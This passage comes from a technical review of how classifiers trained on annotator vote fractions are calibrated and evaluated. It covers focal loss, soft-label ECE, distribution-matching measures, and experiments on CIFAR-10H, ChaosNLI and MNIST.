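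The inverse correction also fails if the model never learned the shift that the weight should produce. Goto (2026), in *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, trained LightGBM models to recommend 24 bank products, with weights from 78 to more than 8 million. The weights reduced a quality score for each customer's top seven recommendations from 0.808 to 0.117. Adding log w to the unweighted model's logits reproduced only 23% of that drop.

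Much of the trouble came from the roughly 17% of predictions that were so close to 1 that the software stored them as exactly 1. No formula can separate predictions once they are identical. The logit can also shift too little if a setting limits how far each tree can move it. With 60 trees, a learning rate of 0.05 and a limit of 1, the logit can move by at most 3 from its starting value, but a weight of 1,000 requires a shift of 6.9, so subtracting 6.9 overcorrects. Fitting a separate rising curve for each product on held-out data brought the score back to 0.784. Goto's scores measure ranking, not calibration, but in either case the formula works only if the full shift occurs.

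Some developers change the data instead of the loss. Discarding negatives at random has the same effect on the target as weighting the positives, and the same kind of correction undoes it. SMOTE, which creates new positives by blending existing ones, also changes the distribution of the positives' features. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the correction formula failed to repair the calibration of a model trained with SMOTE, and ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096.

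### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies each part of cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction gets closer to the answer, so training concentrates on hard examples:

loss = −y(1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − y)q^γ log(1 − q)

With γ = 0, this loss is cross-entropy. Developers often use γ = 2, and one calculation with the rude comment shows that the loss is then not proper.

| Prediction q, for a label of 0.7 | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
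|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.58 | 0.642 | 0.155 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.199 |

When the true probability is 0.7 and γ is 2, focal loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.58, and the correct prediction of 0.7 has a higher loss than 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that with two classes and any γ above 0, the prediction that minimises the loss is underconfident unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. It stays on the correct side of 0.5, so the yes/no answers don't suffer.

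They also derive the inverse, which needs no extra data:

y = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)), where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v]

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, found that for two classes this is almost the same as multiplying the logit by 0.95γ + 0.85. With γ = 2, the factor is 2.75, so focal loss in effect divides the target logits by 2.75.

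Despite this, several studies found that focal loss improved calibration on test data. Both groups give the same explanation: an overfitted network is overconfident on new data, focal loss makes it less confident, and the two errors can cancel. Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs fit this explanation. The best γ was 0 for their smallest network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when the largest network was trained on only a tenth of the data. For the large networks, applying the inverse formula made calibration worse, because it removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the overconfidence from overfitting. On most of 30 other datasets, cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss.

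Soft labels may leave less overconfidence for focal loss to offset. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied label smoothing to the hard labels, ECE rose sharply as γ increased, and the inverse formula largely removed the effect. Vote fractions have finite target logits too, so focal loss could well make models trained on them underconfident, but the experiments did not include vote fractions.

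## How is calibration measured when the labels are fractions?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. It sorts the cases into bins by prediction, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of ones:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |average prediction − share of ones|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, and n is the total. When every label is 0 or 1, the share of ones is the average label, so we can extend the formula to soft labels by replacing only the share of ones with the average label. Leznik (2026) proposes this version, which we call soft-label ECE, in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. With hard labels, it equals ordinary ECE.

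Suppose a model has scored ten comments, and the bins are 0.2 wide.

| Bin | Average prediction | Vote fractions | Average vote fraction | Share with a yes majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 against the majority-vote labels, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 against the vote fractions. Rounding also changes the direction of the error in the top bin. A prediction of 0.9 is too high for comments that 80% of readers find rude, but it looks too low when every label is rounded to 1.

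### Scoring against rounded labels

Leznik simulated cases with a single feature x, spread evenly from −3 to 3, and a soft label equal to the sigmoid of 2x. One model outputs exactly the soft label, and a second, overconfident model triples the logit. Measured against labels rounded to 0 or 1, the exact model has an ECE of 0.115 and the overconfident model has an ECE of 0.039, so the overconfident model looks better calibrated. Soft-label ECE is 0 for the exact model and 0.077 for the overconfident one.

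The exact model's ECE of 0.115 is the average distance between a soft label and its rounded value, so it stays the same from 500 cases to 10,000. When Leznik softened the labels so that they all lay between 0.18 and 0.82, the exact model's ECE rose to 0.329, while a model that output random numbers got 0.256.

Rounding distorts other measures too. It turns a label of 0.52 and a prediction of 0.48, which nearly match, into 1 and 0. Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, give an example with labels and predictions close to 0.5. After rounding, none of the model's positive predictions was correct, even though its original predictions were closer to the labels than in their other two examples. In a 2023 sound-detection competition, the organisers dropped six of the 17 kinds of sound from the evaluation because rounding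 left them with too few positive labels.

### Scoring against random outcomes

Leznik also makes the stronger claim that overconfident models score better on ECE even when each outcome is drawn at random, with the soft label as its probability of being 1. If the soft label is 0.51, a prediction of 0.51 is off by about 0.5 whether the outcome is 0 or 1, while a prediction of 0.99 is off by 0.99 only 49% of the time and by 0.01 otherwise.

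ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the prediction. Of 10,000 cases that each have a 0.51 probability of outcome 1, about 5,100 have that outcome, so the gap is close to 0 for a prediction of 0.51 and about 0.48 for a prediction of 0.99. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome, averaged over single cases, is slightly smaller for 0.99 (0.490 against 0.500), but it is not a proper loss.

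Leznik concedes in the introduction that the exact model's ECE approaches zero as the sample grows. The paper's experiments all use rounded outcomes. The table's figures for rounded labels are Leznik's averages, and those for random outcomes come from a calculation for the same two models.

| Cases | Exact model, rounded labels | Overconfident model, rounded labels | Exact model, random outcomes | Overconfident model, random outcomes |
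|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.115 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.077 |

With random outcomes, ECE ranks the two models correctly even with 500 cases. The exact model's remaining error is sampling noise. If a bin holds 100 cases with a true probability of 0.7, the share of ones has a standard deviation of √(0.21/100), or 0.046. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

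*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that this overestimate can vary in size between models, which can distort comparisons. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), statistical tests based on the uncorrected estimate also reject well-calibrated models too often. The usual remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this correction worked best among the binned measures when every bin held the same number of cases.

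The correction needs a change for soft labels. As *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes it, the correction estimates the variance of a bin's average label ȳ as ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n_b. This is right for labels of 0 and 1, but vote fractions vary less, so the formula would subtract too much. Dividing the observed variance of the bin's labels by n_b gives a better estimate. If ten readers vote on each comment and all the comments in a bin have the same yes-rate, the standard deviation of the average label is smaller than the formula implies by a factor of √10.

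Tao and colleagues draw 100 sets of hard labels from the annotators' votes, compute ECE for each set and average the results. This removes the bias from rounding, but not the sampling noise, because each of the 100 values is too high on average. Soft-label ECE makes the same comparison without random draws.

### Baan and colleagues' case against ECE

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the annotators' exact split on every item. It shows that ECE measured against the majority vote can score such a model as miscalibrated.

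In the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people per item judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With three possible answers, researchers usually compute expected calibration error (ECE) by comparing, in each bin, the model's average confidence (the probability it gives its top answer) with how often that answer is correct. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to score an "oracle" that outputs the actual vote fractions. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the task.

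This is an objection to majority-vote labels rather than to binning. Soft-label ECE gives the oracle a perfect score. But Baan and colleagues want predictions to match the annotators on each item, and propose three measures for this:

- Distribution error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual vote fractions. For a yes/no question, this is |q − y|.
- Entropy error (EntCE) is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the label. A negative value means that the model is more certain than the annotators.
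- The ranking score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order as the annotators do. For a yes/no question, it equals accuracy against the majority vote, apart from ties.

They then divided RoBERTa's logits by a constant to reduce its overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer had almost no error too. They chose the constant on the test data, so these results are the method's best case.

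### What bins hide

If a model predicts 0.7 for two comments with vote fractions of 0.5 and 0.9, its soft-label ECE is exactly zero. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the loss that arises when cases with different yes-rates share a prediction the grouping loss. They use a known result that splits the expected value of any proper loss into three parts. For the two comments, with one random reader's answer as the label, the expected squared error is

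0.21 = 0 (calibration) + 0.04 (grouping) + 0.17 (irreducible)

The irreducible part comes from readers' disagreement over each comment, and no model can remove it. The grouping part would be zero if the model predicted 0.5 and 0.9. ECE estimates only the calibration part, so it shouldn't be the sole basis for choosing a model. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* classifies calibration errors as improper scores for the same reason.

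Bins can also hide calibration errors. If a model predicts 0.62 for comments with an average label of 0.72, and 0.78 for equally many comments with an average label of 0.68, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 shows no gap. Narrower bins would reveal the errors, but each would contain fewer cases, so the estimates would be noisier. The smooth calibration error doesn't need bins, but it is also zero for the two comments at 0.7.

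The grouping loss is difficult to estimate when each case has only one hard label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound on it by looking for regions of the data where cases with the same prediction have different shares of ones. When several people have voted on each case, a developer can compare the prediction directly with the vote fraction.

### Case-by-case measures

Cross-entropy, squared error and KL divergence against the soft label can each be computed for a single case. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports both cross-entropy and KL divergence for predictions on CIFAR-10H. These two always rank models in the same order on the same test cases, because they differ only by the entropy of the labels, which is the same for every model.

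The table shows how five measures judge three predictions for the rude comment, whose label is 0.7.

| Prediction | Squared error | KL divergence | Absolute difference | Entropy difference | 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.2 | −0.29 | 0.95 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the prediction and the label from their midpoint. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) used its square root as the main measure because, unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and has an upper limit. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) also reports it, together with half the sum of absolute differences.

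*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) warns that the Jensen–Shannon score can be close to its maximum even when a prediction is wrong. The paper proves that the score is never below "soft accuracy", which for a yes/no question is 1 − |q − y|. In the table, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.88 out of 1, although it wrongly implies that most readers find the comment harmless. Its soft accuracy of 0.6 is easier to interpret, because it means the model placed 60% of the votes correctly.

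*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) describes entropy correlation as the correlation, across all items in a test set, between the entropy of the human labels and the entropy of the predictions. A high value means that the model is least certain where people disagree most. It does not measure whether the predictions are right, so a model that outputs 1 − y for every comment gets a perfect correlation of 1. In Kurniawan and colleagues' simulations, entropy correlation was almost unrelated to the other measures, with correlations of at most 0.16. It can also require more annotators. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, about 10 per training item were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but entropy correlation needed 20 to 50.

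#### A problem with absolute differences

The organisers of a competition on predicting annotators' disagreement stopped using cross-entropy in 2025. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found cross-entropy's behaviour counterintuitive. For instance, a perfect prediction for a label of 0.7 has a higher loss (0.611) than a prediction of 0.6 for a label of 1 (0.511).

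For yes/no and other unordered answers, they chose the Manhattan distance, which for a yes/no question is 2|q − y|. For ratings, they chose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the scale to turn the prediction into the label. So if everyone rates a comment 5, predicting 4 is a smaller error than predicting 1.

But the absolute difference rewards overconfidence when there are few votes. Suppose 90% of all readers would call a comment ironic, and five of them vote. All five say yes 59% of the time, so the median vote fraction is 1. The expected absolute difference is 0.118 for the correct prediction of 0.9 and 0.100 for a prediction of 1. The competition's irony dataset averages about five votes per item, so this could affect its rankings. Baan and colleagues call their distribution error a proper scoring rule, but that holds only if the vote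 fraction equals the true yes-rate. With ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, the difference between the two is small.

### The floor under the scores

Even a model that knows the yes-rate p of every comment can't predict which readers will vote. With m independent votes per comment, the expected squared error of a prediction q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m

No model can score below the second term. The table gives the expected scores of a perfect prediction for a comment with a yes-rate of 0.7.

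| Votes | Squared error | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.611 | 0.120 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.611 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.611 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so collecting more votes per comment doesn't lower the minimum expected loss. Subtracting the entropy of the vote fraction gives a KL divergence, but even a model that predicts the true yes-rate scores above zero on average, because vote fractions from small samples have less entropy on average than the yes-rate itself. A KL divergence of 0.055 may therefore be a perfect result with ten votes per comment and a poor one with 100.

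For squared error, a developer can estimate the floor from the votes and subtract it. If a fraction y of a comment's m votes are yes, the estimate is y(1 − y)/(m − 1), which requires at least two votes per comment. For seven yes votes out of ten, it is 0.023. Averaged over many comments, the corrected score estimates the squared distance between the predictions and the yes-rates.

Baan and colleagues estimated an error floor experimentally. For each ChaosNLI item, they treated the split among 20 of the 100 annotators as a prediction and scored it against the split among all 100. RoBERTa's errors were far larger than this human reference's. The 100 votes included the 20, so the reference has somewhat lower errors than 20 new annotators would, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

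### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do comments with a prediction of 0.7 get 70% yes votes on average? | Soft-label ECE |
| Does each prediction match readers' split on that comment? | Squared error minus its floor |
| Which of two models better predicts what readers will say? | Cross-entropy or squared error on the same votes |
| Does the model recognise disputed comments? | Entropy correlation |
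| How often will the majority of a panel say yes? | ECE against majority-vote labels |
| How often does the predicted event happen? | ECE against real outcomes |

One vote per comment is enough to compare two models, because the lowest achievable score is the same for both. Majority-vote labels are a valid basis for measuring calibration if a website acts on a panel's majority vote, but the test panels must then be the same size as the website's.

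Soft-label measures treat the labels as correct, which is a problem when the labels are estimates of something else. Leznik recommends soft-label ECE for experts' stated confidence as well, arguing that a biopsy result doesn't make a radiologist's 70% wrong. That is true of a single result, but the results of 100 cases rated 70% can show that the ratings are too high or too low. In the earlier example of overcautious dermatologists, only 40% of the lesions labelled 0.7 are cancers, yet a model that copies the labels has a soft-label ECE of zero.

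Calibration must therefore be measured against real outcomes whenever a prediction is meant to give the chance of an event, such as cancer, rain or a purchase. Developers can test the soft labels the same way before training, by computing the ECE of the radiologist's stated probabilities against biopsy results. With 100 lesions in a bin, the share of cancers has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.3 but not one of 0.02.

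## Are models trained on soft labels better calibrated in experiments?

Models trained on soft labels are better calibrated when researchers measure calibration against annotators' votes. The same models can look worse calibrated than models trained on hard labels when the comparison uses majority-vote labels. Cheng and colleagues ran one small test on bird photographs, and other researchers have compared soft and hard labels on everyday photographs, handwritten digits, sentences and medical scans.

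### Fifty votes per photograph

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created CIFAR-10H by asking 2,571 people to sort 10,000 low-resolution photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. They then trained eight kinds of image network from scratch, on 9,000 photographs at a time. They trained each network once on the fraction of people who chose each category and once on the hard labels that came with the photographs.

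On 50,000 other photographs from the same collection, soft labels raised accuracy only from 83.5% to 84.5% but lowered cross-entropy against the original hard labels from 0.7 to 0.5. On less familiar pictures, such as zebras, which the networks should label as horses, cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Cross-entropy improved more than accuracy because the soft-label networks were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Peterson and colleagues did not compute ECE.

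In a second experiment in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, the researchers first trained the eight networks on 50,000 photographs with hard labels, then trained them further on 9,000 CIFAR-10H photographs with several kinds of label. The table gives the networks' average cross-entropy.

| Labels in the second stage | Against votes | Against original labels | Against original labels, newer photographs |
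|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Original labels with mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Average votes for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Vote fractions | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Hard labels drawn from the votes each epoch | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The gap between two scores that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh report for the same dataset suggests that the votes have an average entropy of about 0.15. A better model could therefore avoid about 0.38 of a loss of 0.53, and training on vote fractions removed more than half of that avoidable loss.

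Training on vote fractions did not lower the loss when networks were tested against the original labels of photographs from the same collection. Seven of the eight networks had a slightly higher loss than with hard labels, and the eighth had the same loss. A likely reason is that people misread some tiny photographs that a well-trained network classifies correctly. A network trained to match their votes then gives the true category too low a probability.

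All eight networks did better on the newer photographs when trained on vote fractions than when trained on hard labels. Giving every photograph in a category, such as cats, the average vote fractions for that category worked nearly as well. Using each photograph's own votes instead of the average helped the networks predict people's votes, but hardly helped them predict the category of new photographs.

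Gheibi and Ghazizadeh did measure ECE on CIFAR-10H. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 8,000 of the photographs and tested it on the other 2,000. They repeated this with ten random seeds, each with its own split and starting weights.

| Training labels | ECE | KL divergence from votes | Squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote fractions | 0.019 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 86.9% |
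| Hard labels drawn from the votes each epoch | 0.019 | 0.352 | 0.155 | 87.0% |
| Majority vote | 0.070 | 0.575 | 0.194 | 85.7% |
| Majority vote with label smoothing | 0.060 | 0.473 | 0.179 | 85.9% |
| Majority vote with mixup | 0.098 | 0.399 | 0.150 | 88.2% |

Training on vote fractions gave an ECE about a quarter of that from majority-vote labels, and the difference is roughly ten times the variation between seeds. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh don't specify which labels they computed ECE against. The KL divergence doesn't have this ambiguity, and it was also clearly lower with vote fractions. Drawing a new hard label each epoch worked just as well as training on vote fractions, as expected, because the two methods have the same expected loss.

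Of the methods in the table, mixup gave the highest accuracy and, by a small margin, the lowest squared error, but it also had the worst ECE. Choosing a method by accuracy alone would therefore have selected the worst-calibrated network.

ECE can also make a poor network look good. As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each photograph the votes for some other photograph. The network trained on these labels learned almost nothing. Its accuracy was 12%, and its cross-entropy was 2.297, almost exactly what a network gets by giving each of the ten categories a probability of 0.1. Yet its ECE was 0.029, less than half that of the network trained on majority votes.

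### Soft labels or corrected labels?

Part of the benefit that Peterson and colleagues found could come from correcting wrong labels, since fifty people looking at a photograph may reveal that its original label was wrong. Majority voting also corrects such labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh avoid this problem by using the majority votes of the same annotators as their hard labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the two effects separately. They collected new labels for about 3,000 MNIST digits and about 2,500 artificial digits, which a network had generated by blending two digits. On average, six people labeled each image by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The soft label is the average of their answers, with "unsure" counting half as much as "yes". The new majority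 label differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the artificial ones, whose original labels came from another network.

The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority-vote labels and the soft labels, with six seeds each. The table shows the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three.

| Test images | KL divergence, original labels | KL divergence, new majority vote | KL divergence, soft labels |
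|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, contested | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Artificial, unanimous | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Artificial, contested | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

For the contested MNIST digits, new majority-vote labels account for about a third of the total improvement and soft labels for the rest. For the contested artificial digits, where many more labels needed correcting, the new majority-vote labels account for over 60%. Comparing vote fractions with the original labels can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of soft labels.

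Soft labels made no difference to LeNet's KL divergence on images where annotators agreed. This is expected when votes are unanimous, although the two simpler networks did improve on the unanimous artificial digits. Six matching votes also don't guarantee that everyone would read the image the same way. If one person in ten misreads a digit, six people will still all give the right answer 53% of the time.

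The results for squared error on the contested images are similar. Replacing majority-vote labels with soft labels reduced LeNet's error from 0.28 to 0.19 on MNIST and from 0.24 to 0.16 on the artificial digits. Accuracy on these images rose by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, respectively.

Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult images, so the average benefit on an ordinary sample of digits would be smaller. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the CIFAR-10H photographs accounted for most of the disagreement among annotators. Soft labels should therefore help little when a dataset contains few disputed cases.

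### Language models and disputed sentences

The ChaosNLI sentence pairs are a harder test because people disagree about most of them to some degree. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* trained DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on 2,179 of the pairs and tested it on 467 others, using five random seeds. The model had already learned the task from other datasets with hard labels.

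One aim was to test whether label smoothing, which needs no extra annotators, could replace the votes. A smoothing strength of 0.3 spreads 30% of the probability equally over the three possible answers, so the majority answer gets 0.8 and the other two get 0.1 each. The researcher tried five strengths, three of which are in the table.

| Training labels | Soft-label ECE | ECE against majority vote | KL divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
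|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.49 |
| Smoothing of 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.49 |
| Smoothing of 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.46 |
| Smoothing of 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.45 |
| Vote fractions | 0.031 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.64 |

Training on vote fractions cut expected calibration error (ECE) by two thirds when measured against soft labels, but nearly tripled it when measured against majority-vote labels. Both results are correct because predicting how people's votes split is different from predicting the majority's answer. The two accuracies, 77.8% and 76.9%, were close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

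Well-chosen smoothing brought soft-label ECE down to 0.050. Training on vote fractions gave a lower soft-label ECE than smoothing in only six of nine combinations of data split and seed, so its advantage in calibration is less certain than it appears from the table. It gave lower KL divergence, lower squared error and higher entropy correlation in all nine.

Smoothing doesn't match the votes because it treats every sentence pair alike. The researcher sorted the test pairs into three equal groups by how much people disagreed and computed the KL divergence for each group.

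| Training labels | Least disputed | Middle | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing of 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing of 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Vote fractions | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Training on vote fractions helped most on the disputed pairs, as it had with the digits. Heavy smoothing did even better on those pairs, but it more than doubled the divergence on the least disputed ones. A developer who wanted to apply heavy smoothing only to the disputed pairs would need votes to identify them.

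Splitting the squared error into parts shows the same thing. Training on vote fractions instead of majority-vote labels reduced the calibration part from 0.033 to 0.005, and smoothing of 0.3 reduced it to 0.012. Vote fractions also raised resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate items with different vote fractions, from 0.160 to 0.171, while smoothing left it almost unchanged at 0.161.

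Rescaling the logits after training didn't close the gap either. Even when the researcher fitted the scale to the votes, the best smoothed model had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.49. Using one scale for all items can make a model more or less confident overall, but it adds no information about which items are ambiguous.

#### Scoring a model on what it was trained on

KL divergence from the vote fractions differs only by a constant from the loss used to train a soft-label model. A model trained on majority votes is therefore scored on a quantity it wasn't trained to minimize. This gives soft-label models some advantage in most of these comparisons, even though the researchers always test on new items.

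The ChaosNLI experiment includes two checks on this. First, no model was trained to optimize entropy correlation, the measure on which vote fractions had their clearest lead. Second, the researcher built training labels from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested against the other 20. Training on vote fractions still gave a KL divergence of 0.171, against 0.212 for the better of two smoothing strengths, and an entropy correlation of 0.58 against 0.42. So the model had not just learned the habits of particular annotators. But all 100 came from the same pool, and people recruited elsewhere might split differently.

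RoBERTa, a language model about four times as large, benefited more from vote fractions. Its KL divergence fell from 0.356 to 0.145, and its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.4%. Neither model generates text as current chatbots do, and the researcher leaves such models for future work.

#### The same sentences with a weaker model

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (written in 2025 and revised in July 2026) reports a much smaller benefit on ChaosNLI. The experiments used existing models to turn each text or photograph into a fixed list of numbers, and trained only a small network on those numbers. They compared training on vote fractions with training on majority-vote labels across three datasets, with ten seeds each.

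| Dataset | Votes per item | KL divergence, majority vote | KL divergence, vote fractions | Reduction | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed CIFAR-10H photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN, politeness of texts | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

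The three reductions in KL divergence average 20%, although the paper reports an average of 32%. Only the reduction on the photographs reaches 32%. All three reductions are statistically significant, but accuracy rose significantly only on ChaosNLI.

DeBERTa's KL divergence on ChaosNLI fell by 40%, from 0.226 to 0.136, so the benefit of training on vote fractions seems to depend heavily on the model. The small network classified only about half of the sentence pairs correctly, and a model that can't predict whether one sentence follows from another has little chance of predicting how many people will think it does, whatever labels it is trained on.

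The researchers did not measure ECE, but they found that validation loss began to rise earlier with majority-vote labels than with vote fractions, a sign of overfitting. The best settings on ChaosNLI used 20 epochs for vote fractions and 15 for majority votes.

### How many votes does training need?

Few datasets have 50 or 100 votes per item. To see how much a developer loses with fewer, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* draws small random samples of the votes and trains on the resulting fractions. It repeats the experiment on DICES-990, a dataset in which at least 58 people rated each of 990 conversations as safe or unsafe, which is a yes/no task like the rude comment.

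| Votes behind each training label | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, KL divergence | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all votes | 0.232 | 0.48 | 0.323 | 0.44 |
| 3, as a fraction | 0.154 | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.65 |
| 10, as a fraction | 0.144 | 0.61 | 0.065 | 0.72 |
| 50, as a fraction | 0.137 | 0.65 | 0.058 | 0.75 |
| All (100 or 58), as a fraction | 0.135 | 0.65 | 0.054 | 0.77 |

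On both datasets, the fraction from three random votes was a better training label than the majority of all the votes. The fraction is a poor estimate for any single item, but its errors are random and tend to average out over similar items, unlike the errors from rounding to the majority label.

Three votes would not be quite as good in practice, because the researcher used all 100 votes on the ChaosNLI validation items to decide when to stop training, which a developer with a small budget could not do. The researcher calls the DICES-990 result exploratory and did not report ECE or compare against label smoothing. But the KL divergence was 83% lower with the full vote fractions than with majority-vote labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

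Adding imaginary votes can partly make up for having few real ones. With ten votes per ChaosNLI item, adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers reduced the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the 0.136 that the same model reached with 100 real votes. For a yes/no question, the equivalent is half a vote for each answer, which changes the rude comment's label from 0.7 to 7.5/11, or 0.68. The effect is larger when the votes are unanimous: five yes votes out of five give a label of 0.92 instead of 1. With only three votes per ChaosNLI item, adding a third of a vote to each answer barely changed the KL divergence, and adding a whole vote raised it.

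Recalibration seems to need even fewer votes. Tao and colleagues rescaled the logits of trained models using one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example, and this worked as well as using the full distribution of votes on all their benchmarks. The method suits a developer who already has a trained model and can collect a few new answers, though it has the same limits as any method that scales all logits by a single factor.

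#### Fractions or changing hard labels?

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether a small number of votes is better used as a fraction or as a series of hard labels. They drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes for each CIFAR-10H photograph and trained models on them in three ways. The table shows the models' cross-entropy against the full set of votes, averaged over five seeds.

| Votes per photograph | Vote fraction | New random draw each epoch | One vote per epoch in turn (multipass) |
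|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels did better in every row, and so did a second version of multipass with the votes in a different order. Since the expected loss is the same for fractions and random draws, any difference must come from how training proceeds. A network may memorise a misleading fraction more easily than a label that keeps changing, which could explain the difference. Consistent with this, the advantage of hard labels was larger for photographs whose sampled votes were further from the full set, but the correlation was weak, between 0.05 and 0.16.

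This evidence is weak. With five seeds, even a method that does better with every seed has a p-value of 0.031, and none of the twelve comparisons remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trend is also uneven: every method did worse with 50 votes than with 25. Vote fractions scored 0.563 here with 50 votes, but 0.510 in the main experiment, where each photograph had its original 51 or so. Drawing votes at random from those 51 adds some noise, but the difference is unexplained and larger than the differences between the methods.

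Gheibi and Ghazizadeh recommend multipass when a developer has the individual votes. It adds no overhead, so it is worth trying as long as the labels change during training. When they kept each random draw for 50 epochs, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669, most of the way to the 0.728 measured with majority-vote labels.

### Yes/no tasks with a diagnosis to check

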